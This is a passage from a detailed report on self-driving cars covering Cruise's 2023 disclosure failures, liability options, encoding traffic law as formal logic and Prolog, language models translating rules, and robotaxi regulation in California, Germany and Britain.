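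Most of the Cruise employees who met the DMV said they had played the full video, though with interruptions. DMV officials said the footage ended when the car first stopped. A forensic check of the engineer's computer could not show which account was right. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency. The Quinn Emanuel report says the dispute does not matter, because Cruise should have told the DMV about the dragging in words.

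Cruise was worse with the press. Its staff told reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately", and kept saying this for hours after its senior leaders knew it was false. The leaders were preoccupied with news stories that blamed Cruise for the first collision and left out the Nissan. Their objection to those stories was justified, but a second inaccurate account was unlikely to help.

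### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. Its best argument is that Cruise gave the full video to NHTSA and showed it to the city on the same day, which makes a plan to hide it from the DMV less likely. But employees recalled colleagues being relieved that the DMV had not noticed, and one reportedly said "we dodged a bullet". Quinn Emanuel was also working for the companies under investigation and did not interview any regulators.

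In November 2024, ten months after the report, Cruise admitted to the crime of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Claims Journal (2024) reports that Cruise made the admission in a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop the charge if the company keeps to the terms. Companies sometimes accept such agreements to avoid the risk of a trial, so the admission is weaker evidence than a conviction, but it is still hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's more charitable conclusion.

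### How the business ended

Cruise's penalties came to about $2.1 million, less than 1% of the verdict against Tesla. Cruise paid $500,000 under the agreement with prosecutors, and NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). California's utilities commission could have imposed another $1.5 million, and Cruise offered $75,000, Fortune (2024) reported. They settled on $112,500.

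Losing the permit did Cruise far more damage. The DMV suspended it on 24 October 2023, saying that the car's behaviour was unsafe and that Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging had made the risk harder to judge. Three days later Cruise told NHTSA that it was pausing driverless operations everywhere, and it later recalled 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it dismissed 24% of its staff in December. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

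General Motors gave cost and competition as its reasons, and the DMV might have suspended the permit over the dragging alone. But by 2 November 2023 Cruise had developed a software update that would have kept the car still. If the software had been the only problem, the suspension could have been fairly short, but the DMV also wanted to know why Cruise had not shared complete data from the start. The DMV's director had been due at Cruise's offices the morning after the collision to discuss expanding the fleet. Instead, Cruise spent the next year trying to regain regulators' trust while Waymo expanded, so the disclosure failure probably made both the cost and the competition worse.

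### Liability when nobody is driving

Neither Vasquez's case nor McGee's establishes who should pay when a car has no human supervisor. The Cruise collision is a useful test of the four main proposals.

One option is to rely on existing product liability law. The injured person would sue the manufacturer and prove a defect. This would be fairly easy in the Cruise case, because the company described the fault in its own recall, and in Tempe, where the Volvo's original brakes offered an obvious alternative design. The best objection is that most cases are harder to prove and involve smaller losses. Proving a defect in software that learned from examples takes expensive experts, and hardly anyone would hire them over a broken wrist or a dented door. Even in Key Largo, with a death and tens of millions of dollars at stake, more than six years passed between the crash and the verdict.

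Another approach, which Koopman and Widen favour, treats the manufacturer as the driver. The manufacturer would be liable for negligence if the car drove less carefully than a competent human should. A jury would not have to understand the software. It could decide that a careful driver who had just hit a pedestrian would not move the car until they knew where she was.

However, a human standard may be too low for a machine. In Tempe, Uber's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when even an attentive driver leaving the bend might not have seen her. Under that standard, a company could escape liability for failing to use information that its car had but a human driver would have lacked. Courts could require the car to perform as well as a competent automated driver, but then they would need the technical experts again.

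Strict liability avoids both problems by making the manufacturer pay for injuries its cars cause, even if no one proves a defect or carelessness. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin have proposed a version for when most cars are highly automated. The manufacturer is in a good position to prevent crashes, and would have a reason to do so whenever prevention cost less than compensation.

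It is hard to decide which injuries a car has caused. The Nissan's driver started the San Francisco collision, and other drivers' mistakes contributed to many of Waymo's serious crashes. If robotaxi companies paid for all of these, they would be subsidising bad human drivers, and higher fares could keep people in more dangerous cars. Courts would still have to decide who was at fault if the companies paid only for crashes their cars caused through their own errors. In the Cruise case, a court could at least separate the two impacts from the dragging, though doctors might struggle to tell which injuries each caused.

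An insurance-first scheme postpones that argument. The car's insurer compensates the victim promptly, then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer or another driver. Britain chose this approach in 2018. It is probably the best of the four for injured people, who would not have to wait years for a verdict or find a hit-and-run driver. It makes less difference when a robotaxi company owns its fleet and covers its own losses, because the insurer and the company responsible for the car are the same.

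The main objection is that quick payment can weaken the pressure to fix the fault. An insurer may decide that suing a manufacturer costs more than it would recover, or settle privately and raise premiums, in which case owners would pay for the manufacturer's mistake. An insurer that wanted to recover its money would need the manufacturer's data, which the plaintiffs in Key Largo had trouble getting. Tesla said it could not find important data from the crash, but The Washington Post reported in 2025 that a hacker working for the plaintiffs had recovered it from the car's computer. A law that gave insurers and injured people a right to such data would improve all four approaches.

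## Traffic law written as code

Data from a crashed car help a court only if someone can compare them with a rule, and most road rules are too vague for that. German law requires drivers to keep a "sufficient distance" from the vehicle ahead. A car's sensors can measure the distance but can't determine whether it is sufficient. Researchers have therefore spent more than a decade translating traffic rules into formulas that a computer can check. A car's software can use the formulas to plan lawful manoeuvres, and an investigator can apply them to a recording afterwards.

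*Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (McLachlan, Neil et al., 2021) explains why driving rules are especially hard to translate into code. Traffic law developed as two sets of rules. The rules for manufacturers, such as how to build brakes, are precise and fairly easy to encode, but the rules for drivers use flexible phrases such as "due care and attention", which people understand in context. An automated driving system replaces the driver, so the company that makes it also has to encode the rules for drivers, which means making them as precise as the technical ones.

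### From a statute to a formula

Section 4(1) of the German road traffic regulations (StVO) generally requires drivers to stay far enough back to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, translates this rule in four steps. They worked with Matthias Althoff, whose group has produced much of this research.

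They began by collecting the legal sources, which included court decisions and lawyers' advice as well as the statute. Next they restated the rule in precise everyday language that lawyers could check. Their version covers every vehicle ahead in the same lane, but if another vehicle cuts in, the driver gets a few seconds to restore the gap. They then defined each condition, such as "in front" or "cutting in", as a calculation on the vehicles' positions and speeds that comes out true or false at any moment. Finally they joined the conditions in a formula. In simplified form it reads:

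always (same lane ∧ in front ∧ no cut-in began in the last 3 seconds ⇒ safe distance)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means that if everything on its left is true, the right side must be true. "Always" comes from temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. It means the part in brackets must hold at every moment of the recording, so a driver who gets too close even once has broken the rule. A driver with nobody ahead automatically complies with the rule.

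Another operator, "until", describes sequences. "A until B" means that A stays true until B becomes true. The duty to remain stopped until a school bus turns off its signals has this form. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) uses it to define passing on the right, which German law mostly forbids on motorways. One car passes another on the right if it is behind the other car until it is on its right, and stays on its right until it is in front. The paper puts exceptions, such as acceleration lanes and dense traffic, on the left side of the arrow, so the ban applies only when none of them holds. Its version of the logic can order events but cannot express a duration. The Munich group used metric temporal logic, which allows time limits such as the three seconds after a cut-in.

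A true-or-false check gives the same result for a gap that is ten centimetres too short as for one ten metres too short. Signal temporal logic instead gives a margin of compliance, called robustness. If a car needs a 30-metre gap, a gap of 34 metres has a margin of +4 and a gap of 25 metres has a margin of −5. For an "always" rule, the margin for the whole trip is the lowest margin at any moment. A planner can then choose the manoeuvre with the largest margin.

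Two cars can both have 4 metres to spare while one is closing fast on the car ahead and the other is falling back. *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (Lin, Li and Althoff, 2022) therefore calculates the margin from predictions of how the vehicles will move. An automated vehicle whose planner used this measure obeyed the rules more robustly than the human drivers in the recorded traffic.

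### The Highway Code in Prolog

British researchers have mostly encoded the logical structure of the rules and left the measurements to the car. In *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) went through all 307 rules of the UK Highway Code by hand and wrote 313 rules in Prolog, a programming language that works out what follows from facts and if-then statements. They left out rules that make no sense for a machine, such as the advice against tinted glasses in poor visibility, and split others in two.

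The car sends this program its beliefs about the road and its intended actions. The program returns a list of actions, each labelled "must" or "should", because the Highway Code uses "must" for legal duties and "should" for advice. In thick fog, for example, the car must turn on its headlights and should turn on its fog lights. Collenette and colleagues tested the program with simple simulated cars in basic situations such as traffic lights. The program doesn't check whether its recommendations conflict, and leaves the car to resolve any conflicts. It also depends on the car describing its situation honestly, and the researchers mention Volkswagen, whose cars behaved differently during emissions tests.

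In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) encoded the Highway Code's rules on junctions in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a program can convert to Prolog. A lawyer can read the same text that the car uses. They tested the encoded rules in a simulation with three roads and two junctions, where monitoring programs recorded possible violations and other programs decided whether an exception excused them. One rule tells drivers to stop behind the line at a stop sign and wait for a safe gap in the traffic. Logical English can state this rule clearly, but someone still has to decide how large a safe gap is.

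### How often people break the encoded rules

Once a traffic rule is written as a formula, researchers can check recordings of ordinary traffic against it. The Munich group checked more than 2,500 vehicles, nearly all on German motorways. Esterle and colleagues used recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff later did the same for two German junctions in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*.

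| Recorded traffic | Rule as encoded | How often drivers kept it |
|---|---|---|
| German motorways | Safe distance, assuming a 0.3-second reaction | 62.9% of vehicles |
| | Speed limits | 77.9% of vehicles |
| | No needless hard braking | 94.9% of vehicles |
| | No illegal passing on the right | 99.2% of vehicles |
| | All eight rules tested | 36.6% of vehicles |
| Merging traffic, Germany | Safe distance, assuming a 1-second reaction | About 92% of the time |
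| Merging traffic, China | Safe distance, assuming a 1-second reaction | About 96% of the time |
| Merging traffic, both countries | Safe gap to the vehicle behind when changing lanes | About three in four lane changes |
| Two German junctions | Stand still for 3 seconds before the stop line | About 90% of vehicles |

The motorway figures show that few human drivers kept every rule, and they probably overstate compliance. Each recording lasted only several seconds, so even fewer drivers would have kept every rule over a whole journey. The researchers also assumed that a driver reacts in 0.3 seconds, which is realistic for a computer but not for a person. Two vehicles both travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) would then need a gap of only about 11 metres, compared with about 32 metres for a one-second reaction.

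The 90% figure for the junctions also overstates compliance, because most of the vehicles never came to a stop sign and so could not break the rule. Among those that did, the share that stopped properly must have been lower. Most offenders rolled through slowly, and some stopped on the line or just past it. But the formula was stricter than the law in requiring a three-second stop, a duration the researchers chose. The German sign requires drivers only to stop and give way.

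A high violation rate can therefore mean that people break the law or that the researchers encoded it wrongly. Esterle and colleagues used the recordings partly to find mistakes in their own definitions, and treated a violation rate close to 100% as a probable sign of a mistake. This is a sensible way to catch gross errors, but it can't settle close cases, because a definition that researchers adjust until most drivers pass describes how people drive rather than what the law requires.

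### A safe distance depends on the braking

The best-known attempt to define safe driving mathematically is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed it as a minimum standard for every self-driving car. All three researchers worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology.

For one car following another, RSS considers a bad case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes a moment to react, and until then it may even be accelerating. It then brakes, and must stop before it reaches the front car. The distance it needs is:

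d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's reaction time and a is its greatest acceleration during that time. The hardest the front car can brake is b_max, and b_min is the least braking that the rear car promises to apply. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance, which gives the rear car extra room.

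Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². If b_min is 4 m/s², the rear car needs a gap of 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres. If b_min is 6 m/s², its braking distance falls from 55.1 to 36.75 metres, and the gap it needs falls to 22.0 metres.

*Slow Down, Move Over*, a 2023 case study, describes a machine-checked proof that cars obeying RSS don't collide when one follows another. But the proof covers only cars that brake at b_min or harder. Suppose a company sets b_min at 6 m/s² and, on a wet road, the car manages only 4. Starting 22 metres back, it would hit the stationary car in front at about 12 metres per second, or 27 mph. A company could avoid this by assuming very weak braking, but the gap would become so long that other drivers would keep moving into it. Longer gaps also reduce how many cars a road can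 carry. With cars five metres long, a lane at this speed carries about 2,670 cars an hour with the shorter gap and 1,590 with the longer one.

Choosing b_min means deciding how rare a slippery road or a worn brake must be before the company may ignore it. An engineer can measure how often braking falls below 6 m/s², but that measurement can't settle how often is acceptable. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly argues that the boundary RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. Maierhofer and colleagues also object that RSS has no basis in any national law. Their group's motorway formula does start from a statute, but it also assumes that the rear car brakes at 10 m/s² after 0.3 seconds, so at 20 metres per second it requires a gap of only about 7 metres. Real software may brake far less sharply, as Uber's did in Tempe.

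A regulator could publish the value for everyone, with lower values for rain and ice. That would make the choice public and stop companies from competing by having their cars follow others more closely.

### A van behind a solid line

Many legal words lack the clear meaning of a number like b_min. A van unloading in a narrow street raises several of these difficulties at once. The van blocks the lane, and a solid line separates it from oncoming traffic. *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012) describes a similar case with a truck under French rules. Strictly, the driver behind may not pass. People pass anyway every day, but a car that applied the rule literally would wait until the truck left.

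One difficulty is open texture. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) collects 20 rules from German court decisions about the solid white line. One allows drivers to cross it "only in exceptional cases", but doesn't settle whether a van that has been unloading for two minutes is exceptional. Other decisions rule out crossing to pass a car that is waiting to turn left, or to identify someone who has committed a harmless offence. These help by analogy but don't mention vans. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues (2022) find the same problem in Queensland's overtaking rules, which use phrases such as "clear view" and "safely overtake".

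Courts sometimes replace a vague word with a number. German law requires an overtaking vehicle to be "substantially" faster than the one it passes, and a court has set the minimum speed difference for trucks at 10 km/h. Esterle and colleagues made two reasonable choices that no legislator or court had made. They found no figure for cars, so they used the truck figure. They also had to define dense traffic, which they set at eight or more vehicles within 20 metres.

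Exceptions are easier to handle if the law lists them, as it does for passing on the right, but conflicts between rules are harder. Where a lane ends on a German road, the zipper rule tells drivers in the continuing lane to let the others in one at a time, but on motorways, traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way. Esterle and colleagues point out that the StVO doesn't make either rule an exception to the other, and that courts often divide the blame when two drivers collide. Human drivers can usually settle who goes first with a glance or by slowing a little.

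Passing the van can also endanger pedestrians. Another of the German decisions allows a pedestrian crossing such a road to trust that no vehicle is coming from the left in the oncoming lane, which is where a car passing the van would be. An empty oncoming lane is therefore not enough to make passing safe. The car also has to watch for someone about to step out who is looking the other way.

### Rankings, exceptions and learned judgement

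Some engineers handle conflicts between rules by ranking the rules. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method used at nuTonomy, a self-driving company. Each rule in a rulebook measures how badly a possible outcome violates it. Engineers order the rules by priority, though they don't have to rank every pair. The car chooses an outcome that does better on the more important rules, even if it does worse on the less important ones.

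Suppose an automated car ranks avoiding collisions first, not crossing a solid line second and making progress third. If a stopped van blocks its lane, the car can avoid a collision by waiting or by passing, but passing means crossing the line, so it waits for as long as the van stays. If making progress ranks above the rule about the line, the car will cross to save a few seconds behind a cyclist. To get sensible behaviour, an engineer has to add a rule such as "do not block the street for more than two minutes" and rank it above the rule about the line. The two-minute limit is another choice about what is acceptable, but a ranking makes such choices visible. A reviewer who saw "don't hold up a bus" ranked above "stay stopped for a school bus" would probably have objected before Waymo's cars started passing school buses.

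Defeasible logic is closer to how lawyers reason. Its rules hold by default but give way to stronger ones (*Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, 2023). For the van, one rule could forbid crossing a solid line, and another could permit it when a parked vehicle blocks the lane and the way past is clear. A "superiority relation" ranks the permission above the ban. The logic also has "defeaters", which block a conclusion without proving the opposite. For example, a defeater could cancel the permission if the van's driver is getting back in. When two rules conflict and nobody has ranked them, the program draws neither conclusion.

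The two methods can lead to the same manoeuvre with different legal results. With a rulebook, the car breaks the rule about the line because the alternative is worse, whereas with defeasible logic the rule doesn't apply, which a company would prefer to argue in court. Defeasible logic is therefore better suited to deciding whether a car broke the law, but a rulebook still gives an answer when every option breaks some rule. *Traffic rules compliance checking of automated vehicle maneuvers* (2024) checks compliance with Queensland's rules using a framework that addresses vague terms, exceptions and conflicts together. With either method, someone has to anticipate situations like the one with the van beforehand.

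A system that learns from examples may not need a written list of exceptions. If its training data include enough people driving around stopped vans, it can learn roughly when they do it, how long they wait and how slowly they pass. This is an advantage on streets where no list of exceptions will be complete. But the system may not have learned why people wait, and nobody can read its exceptions and reject a bad one.

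Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, blame this kind of training for many of the offences that automated cars commit. They tested 20 systems from research institutions in a national driving competition in China, where real cars drove on real roads among simulated traffic. 85% of the systems made illegal moves across lane markings, and more than half failed to give way properly to emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic or pedestrians. The organisers designed the 15 test situations to provoke violations, so these are not rates for ordinary driving, and the systems were not commercial robotaxis. Still, the results show that a system good enough to enter a national competition may not reliably obey lane markings.

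### Language models as translators

Language models could combine some of the flexibility of machine learning with rules that people can read. A model can translate a statute into logic for a lawyer and an engineer to check before any car uses it. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) reviews several such projects, including TR2MTL, which turns German and international traffic rules into metric temporal logic.

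Zin and colleagues gave their 20 solid-line rules to GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and asked it to translate them into Prolog. In the most successful method, the model first identified who must do what and under which conditions, then described the road scene, including facts implicit in the rule, and then wrote the code. This method produced 15 correct translations. A simpler prompt with 19 worked examples produced 12, and a prompt that started from controlled English produced 11. With only 20 rules, the differences could be due to chance.

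No method correctly translated the rule that a driver must not begin to overtake if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line, or the rule about what a pedestrian may trust. Both rules matter for the van. The model also turned "stop until the light turns green" into a prohibition with no end, and did not consistently establish which of two conflicting rules takes precedence. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but they would not remove the problem of open texture. GPT-4.1 often translated vague phrases into conditions such as "safe distance" without a number, which is correct because the law doesn't give one.

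A car also has to find the rules that apply where it is. Jian and colleagues split Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and matched them to a catalogue of 227 features of roads and traffic. Before further training, a small language model found about 96% of the features that belonged to a provision, but only 19% of the features it named were correct. If a provision mentioned traffic lights, for example, the model tended to add a junction that wasn't in the text. After they trained it on each feature separately, 76% of the features it named were correct, and it still found 95% of those that belonged.

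The model then wrote out a car's duties in 896 combinations of road features. It scored 0.73 out of 1 for things the car must do and 0.77 for things it must not do, about twice as high as the best alternative. The score measures how many words the answers share with those of human experts, so it is only a rough guide to whether they state the law correctly. The model is good enough for a tool that flags possible offences for a person to review, and experts confirmed the violations it found in the competition. It would be a poor basis for letting a car decide by itself, at speed, that an exception applies. For now, the safer use of these models is to draft rules and exceptions that people approve in advance.

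### Should cars copy human law-breaking?

A car that learns from human drivers will also learn their offences. More than a fifth of the vehicles on the German motorways broke the speed limit, and drivers at the junctions rolled past the stop line. A company can also program an offence deliberately. Tesla let its cars roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph until it removed the feature in a 2022 recall. That is 25 times the speed of 0.1 metres per second above which the German formula for stop signs counts a car as moving.

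Copying human drivers makes an automated car easier for others to predict. A car that stops fully where everyone else rolls through may surprise the driver behind. Following the law literally can also look odd. Collenette and colleagues note that the Highway Code lets drivers turn off their headlights at night on lit streets, which would worry other road users. Maierhofer and colleagues reply that obeying the rules need not disrupt traffic, because automated cars react faster than people. That is convincing for following distances, but quick reactions don't help a car that keeps to the speed limit when everyone around it is speeding.

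The rolling stop is a bad habit to copy, even if it rarely causes a crash. A car can fail to detect someone nearby, and a full stop gives it more time to detect a cyclist it missed at first. It also gives the cyclist time to see what the car is doing. People who roll through stop signs take the same risk, but each of them decides for only one car and may get a ticket. Tesla decided for every car with the feature, and the people crossing in front of those cars had no say in it.

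The school-zone case from October 2026 is less clear. A petition, supported by videos of several incidents, claims that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast when school speed limits are in force, and NHTSA is evaluating it. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026), the preliminary inquiry covers about 1,000 Cybercabs and Model Ys, and the agency has not decided whether to open a full investigation.

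If the claim is true, the cars may have failed to recognise the zones, which is plausible because the limits often apply only at certain hours. Or the software may have recognised them and matched the speed of the surrounding traffic. The cars' records could help to separate these explanations, since a car that missed the sign would tend to keep to the street's normal limit, whereas one that matched the traffic would speed up and slow down with it. Engineers can correct an error such as a missed sign, but matching the traffic would be a policy, and hard to defend near a school, because a car needs nearly three times as much room to brake from 25 mph as from 15.

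Passing the van is different, because waiting behind it protects hardly anyone once the driver has checked that the way is clear. Some new laws hold automated cars to the standard of a careful driver, and even a careful driver would eventually go round. A company should be allowed to program this exception if it writes it down, shows it to the regulator and has the car record each use. The regulator can then reject or narrow the exception, which it cannot do with behaviour that the software learned from other drivers.

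Speeding with the flow of traffic is the hardest case, because a slower car can be a nuisance and sometimes a danger. But if most people drive at 70 mph in a 65 mph zone and the road is safe at that speed, legislators can raise the limit for everyone, which would be better than letting each company choose how far above the limit its cars may go.

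## California, Germany and Britain: laws for cars without drivers

On Saturday 27 September 2025, police in San Bruno, just south of San Francisco, saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn at a traffic light. They pulled it over and found the driver's seat empty. They could not write a ticket, so the department contacted the company instead, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Self-driving cars could receive notices of traffic violations under new law*.

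### Why a ticket needs a driver

San Francisco had complained about this gap in 2022. Jonathan Groveman, a spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), explained in the Miami Herald's *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* that citations for moving violations had to go to a licensed person and counted against that person's licence, because they were meant to change how people drive.

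San Francisco has long been able to fine Waymo for bad parking because a parking ticket applies to the car regardless of who parked it. Waymo got 589 parking tickets there in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). Maxwell (2026) reports in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* that the fines since January 2025 came to $957,008, or about $115 each.

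Waymo's service grew a lot over this period, so the totals don't show that its cars park worse than they used to. But 577 of the tickets came from one stretch of street near Pier 39. A commuter with two tickets from the same kerb would probably park somewhere else, and Waymo could have marked the address off limits on its map. The company says it is working on its parking. But a $115 ticket may cost less than making passengers walk or sending the car round the block, so a company can treat it as a fee. If ordinary traffic fines had been extended to robotaxi companies, they could have treated those as fees too.

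### California's notice of noncompliance

A 2024 California law by Phil Ting, then a member of the state assembly, has let police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" since 1 July 2026. Under section 38752 of the state's Vehicle Code, an officer who sees a violation records the licence plate and what happened, when and where.

According to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer can tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming, then leave the notice where the car's registration papers are kept. The company has 72 hours from receiving the notice to pass it on to the DMV. If the officer reasonably believes that the driving put others at risk of injury, they can mark the notice for priority review, which cuts the deadline to 24 hours.

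The notice carries no automatic fine, whereas a human driver who ran a red light would face a fine and a point on their licence. Assemblymember Phil Ting had said the law would treat driverless cars "as if there was a real person behind the wheel". The notice also creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can contest it. It mainly serves to inform the DMV. Ting's *Public Safety To Improve When Autonomous Vehicles Operate On CA Streets* (2024) describes it as a way to report repeated problems so that the department can adjust a company's permit. The DMV reviews each incident and decides what the company has to correct. Repeated or severe violations can lead to "incremental enforcement actions", up to the loss of the permit, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*.

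The weak point is that the police give the notice to the company, which then gives it to the DMV. Cruise's omissions after the 2023 collision are a good reason not to rely on a company to report on itself. A company would be foolish to hide a notice, because the officer knows about it and the DMV can suspend a permit over a late one. Still, the police could easily send the DMV a copy.

The notice also depends on an officer "observing" a violation. That covers the San Bruno case, but it is less clear whether it covers an officer who watches a recording afterwards. Austin found most of its school bus violations through cameras on the buses.

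Neither the California DMV nor the police appear to have published how many notices officers have issued since July. A count may yet appear, because the DMV lists the notices among the measures that are to replace its reports on disengagements, the occasions when a test car's automated driving ended early. A rise in notices could mean worse driving, more miles driven or closer attention from police. The DMV now collects mileage, so the count could be adjusted for distance. Comparing it with human driving would be harder, because nobody knows how often human drivers make illegal U-turns out of sight of the police.

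### Thirty seconds and two minutes

California's rules for emergencies are stricter. Under section 38751, reproduced by FindLaw, a robotaxi company must staff a phone line for emergency officials and answer within 30 seconds. Each car also needs a two-way voice link that reaches a human within 30 seconds. Whoever answers must be able to stop the car, move it as the official directs or let the official move it. The DMV will not renew or expand a permit unless the company certifies that it complies.

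These rules would have mattered in the San Francisco blackout, when Waymo left dispatchers on hold. Companies would still need enough staff to answer quickly, and the law sets a deadline for answering the phone but not for moving the car.

Officials can also send an emergency geofencing message, which tells a company to keep its cars out of an area. They can identify the area by as little as a street address, and must say how long the restriction will initially last. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The statute sets no deadline for the cars to leave, although some news reports say the company must clear them within two minutes.

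The difference would have mattered during the Chinatown fire, when the city told companies to avoid the area and later asked Waymo to clear Grant Avenue. Under the new law, Waymo would have had to pass such a message to its cars almost immediately. Cars still on their way to Chinatown could have turned back, but a car waiting at a dark junction for a remote assistant might have received the order and stayed where it was. Companies have a reason to prepare for such cases because the DMV can, depending on the circumstances, restrict or suspend a permit when cars violate a geofence.

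### What a company must show first

A company needs a permit before it can carry the public without a driver. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes two stages of testing, first with a safety driver and then without one. Light vehicles must cover 50,000 miles at each stage, and heavy trucks 500,000.

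The 50,000 miles of testing required for light vehicles can expose glaring faults but cannot show that a car is safer than a person. Waymo's fleet was covering that distance about every four hours in the autumn of 2025. Waymo's baseline for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or an average of 0.19 in 50,000 miles. A car as safe as a human driver would have an 83% chance of finishing the test without an injury crash, and a car five times as dangerous would still have a 39% chance.

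Companies must therefore show that their cars are safe mainly through the safety case. The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a comprehensive description of the safety case, with evidence on matters such as cybersecurity, the artificial intelligence and how the company runs its service. The DMV can consult outside experts. A company that wants to expand its operational design domain must update the safety case and, for most light vehicles, test for another 25,000 miles. It must also certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside the domain.

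Once a company has a permit, the DMV can limit how many cars it runs and where, how fast and in what weather they drive. A restriction on location can have effects outside California. After the November 2026 freeway ban, reported by Kelety, Waymo stopped using freeways in other states too, according to Aguilar Prieto.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in regular service. The law is in force, with technical details set out in a 2022 ordinance. The Federal Motor Transport Authority must first approve the vehicle, and the authority responsible under state law must then approve the operating area, the particular roads where it may drive. A federally approved vehicle may therefore still be unsuitable for a given town. Californian cities have no similar power to approve where robotaxis operate. The Assembly Committee on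 Communications and Conveyance (2026) notes in *SB 1246* that a 2024 bill to require local permission for robotaxi services died in committee.

Every journey also needs a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and authorise manoeuvres. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle constantly. If the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must enter a minimal risk condition, suggest a way to proceed and send the supervisor enough data to judge the suggestion.

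This neatly handles the problem of a van unloading behind a solid line. The car stops and proposes crossing the line, and the supervisor decides, so nobody has to specify in advance how long the van must have been there before the car may cross. A human still has the discretion that the law used to leave to the driver, and the authorities know who that person is.

If a blackout or a street festival causes many cars to request help at once, supervisors face the same backlog as Waymo's assistants did. A supervisor can also be wrong, as Waymo's remote assistant was about the school bus in Austin. German law offers some protection by requiring the vehicle to check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders and to stop instead if the manoeuvre would endanger anyone. But software that requests help because it cannot interpret a scene may also fail to detect the danger.

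The law also contains the kind of safety constraint Koopman and Widen want. The vehicle's accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not choose between them based on personal characteristics such as age. If a system broke this rule, the manufacturer could not defend it by showing that it saved more years of life overall.

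### Britain's careful and competent driver

The British Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. The government planned for it to be working from 2026 but later postponed this to late 2027. In late 2026 its main provisions, including the approval of self-driving cars, the licensing of operators and the immunity for users, were still not in force. In 2025 the government decided to bring forward the Act's separate permit scheme for passenger services so that pilot projects for driverless taxis and buses could start from spring 2026.

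Under the main scheme, an "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible for how a car drives itself. This will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer, and it must show that it has the money and competence for the role. If someone in the car could take over, the law calls that person the user-in-charge. While the car is driving itself, the user-in-charge cannot be guilty of speeding or running a red light. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance, and they lose their immunity if the car asks them to take over and they fail to do so in time.

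A robotaxi has no user-in-charge, so a licensed operator must oversee its journeys and deal with breakdowns. The operator and the self-driving entity can be the same company, but the law gives each role its own duties.

The immunity protects people only in cars that the government has decided can drive without someone watching the road. It would not have helped Rafaela Vasquez in Tempe or George McGee in Key Largo, because both were supposed to be watching. This limit is sensible because it stops a company from selling a car as self-driving and then blaming the owner for not watching the road. The difficult cases will come in the seconds after the car signals for someone to take over, when a person who was legally reading a book has to resume driving.

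The British government must write safety principles that aim to make automated cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard is higher than the average driver meets, and it resembles the test that British courts already use for careless driving. The principles must also aim to make the roads safer overall, so reducing net risk is one of the Act's aims but not the only one.

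It will be hard to measure whether a car meets the standard, because no crash rate exists for such drivers. Regulators could compare the car with a simulated attentive driver, as Waymo did after the Santa Monica collision, but they would have to simulate the speed that driver would choose as well as how the driver would brake.

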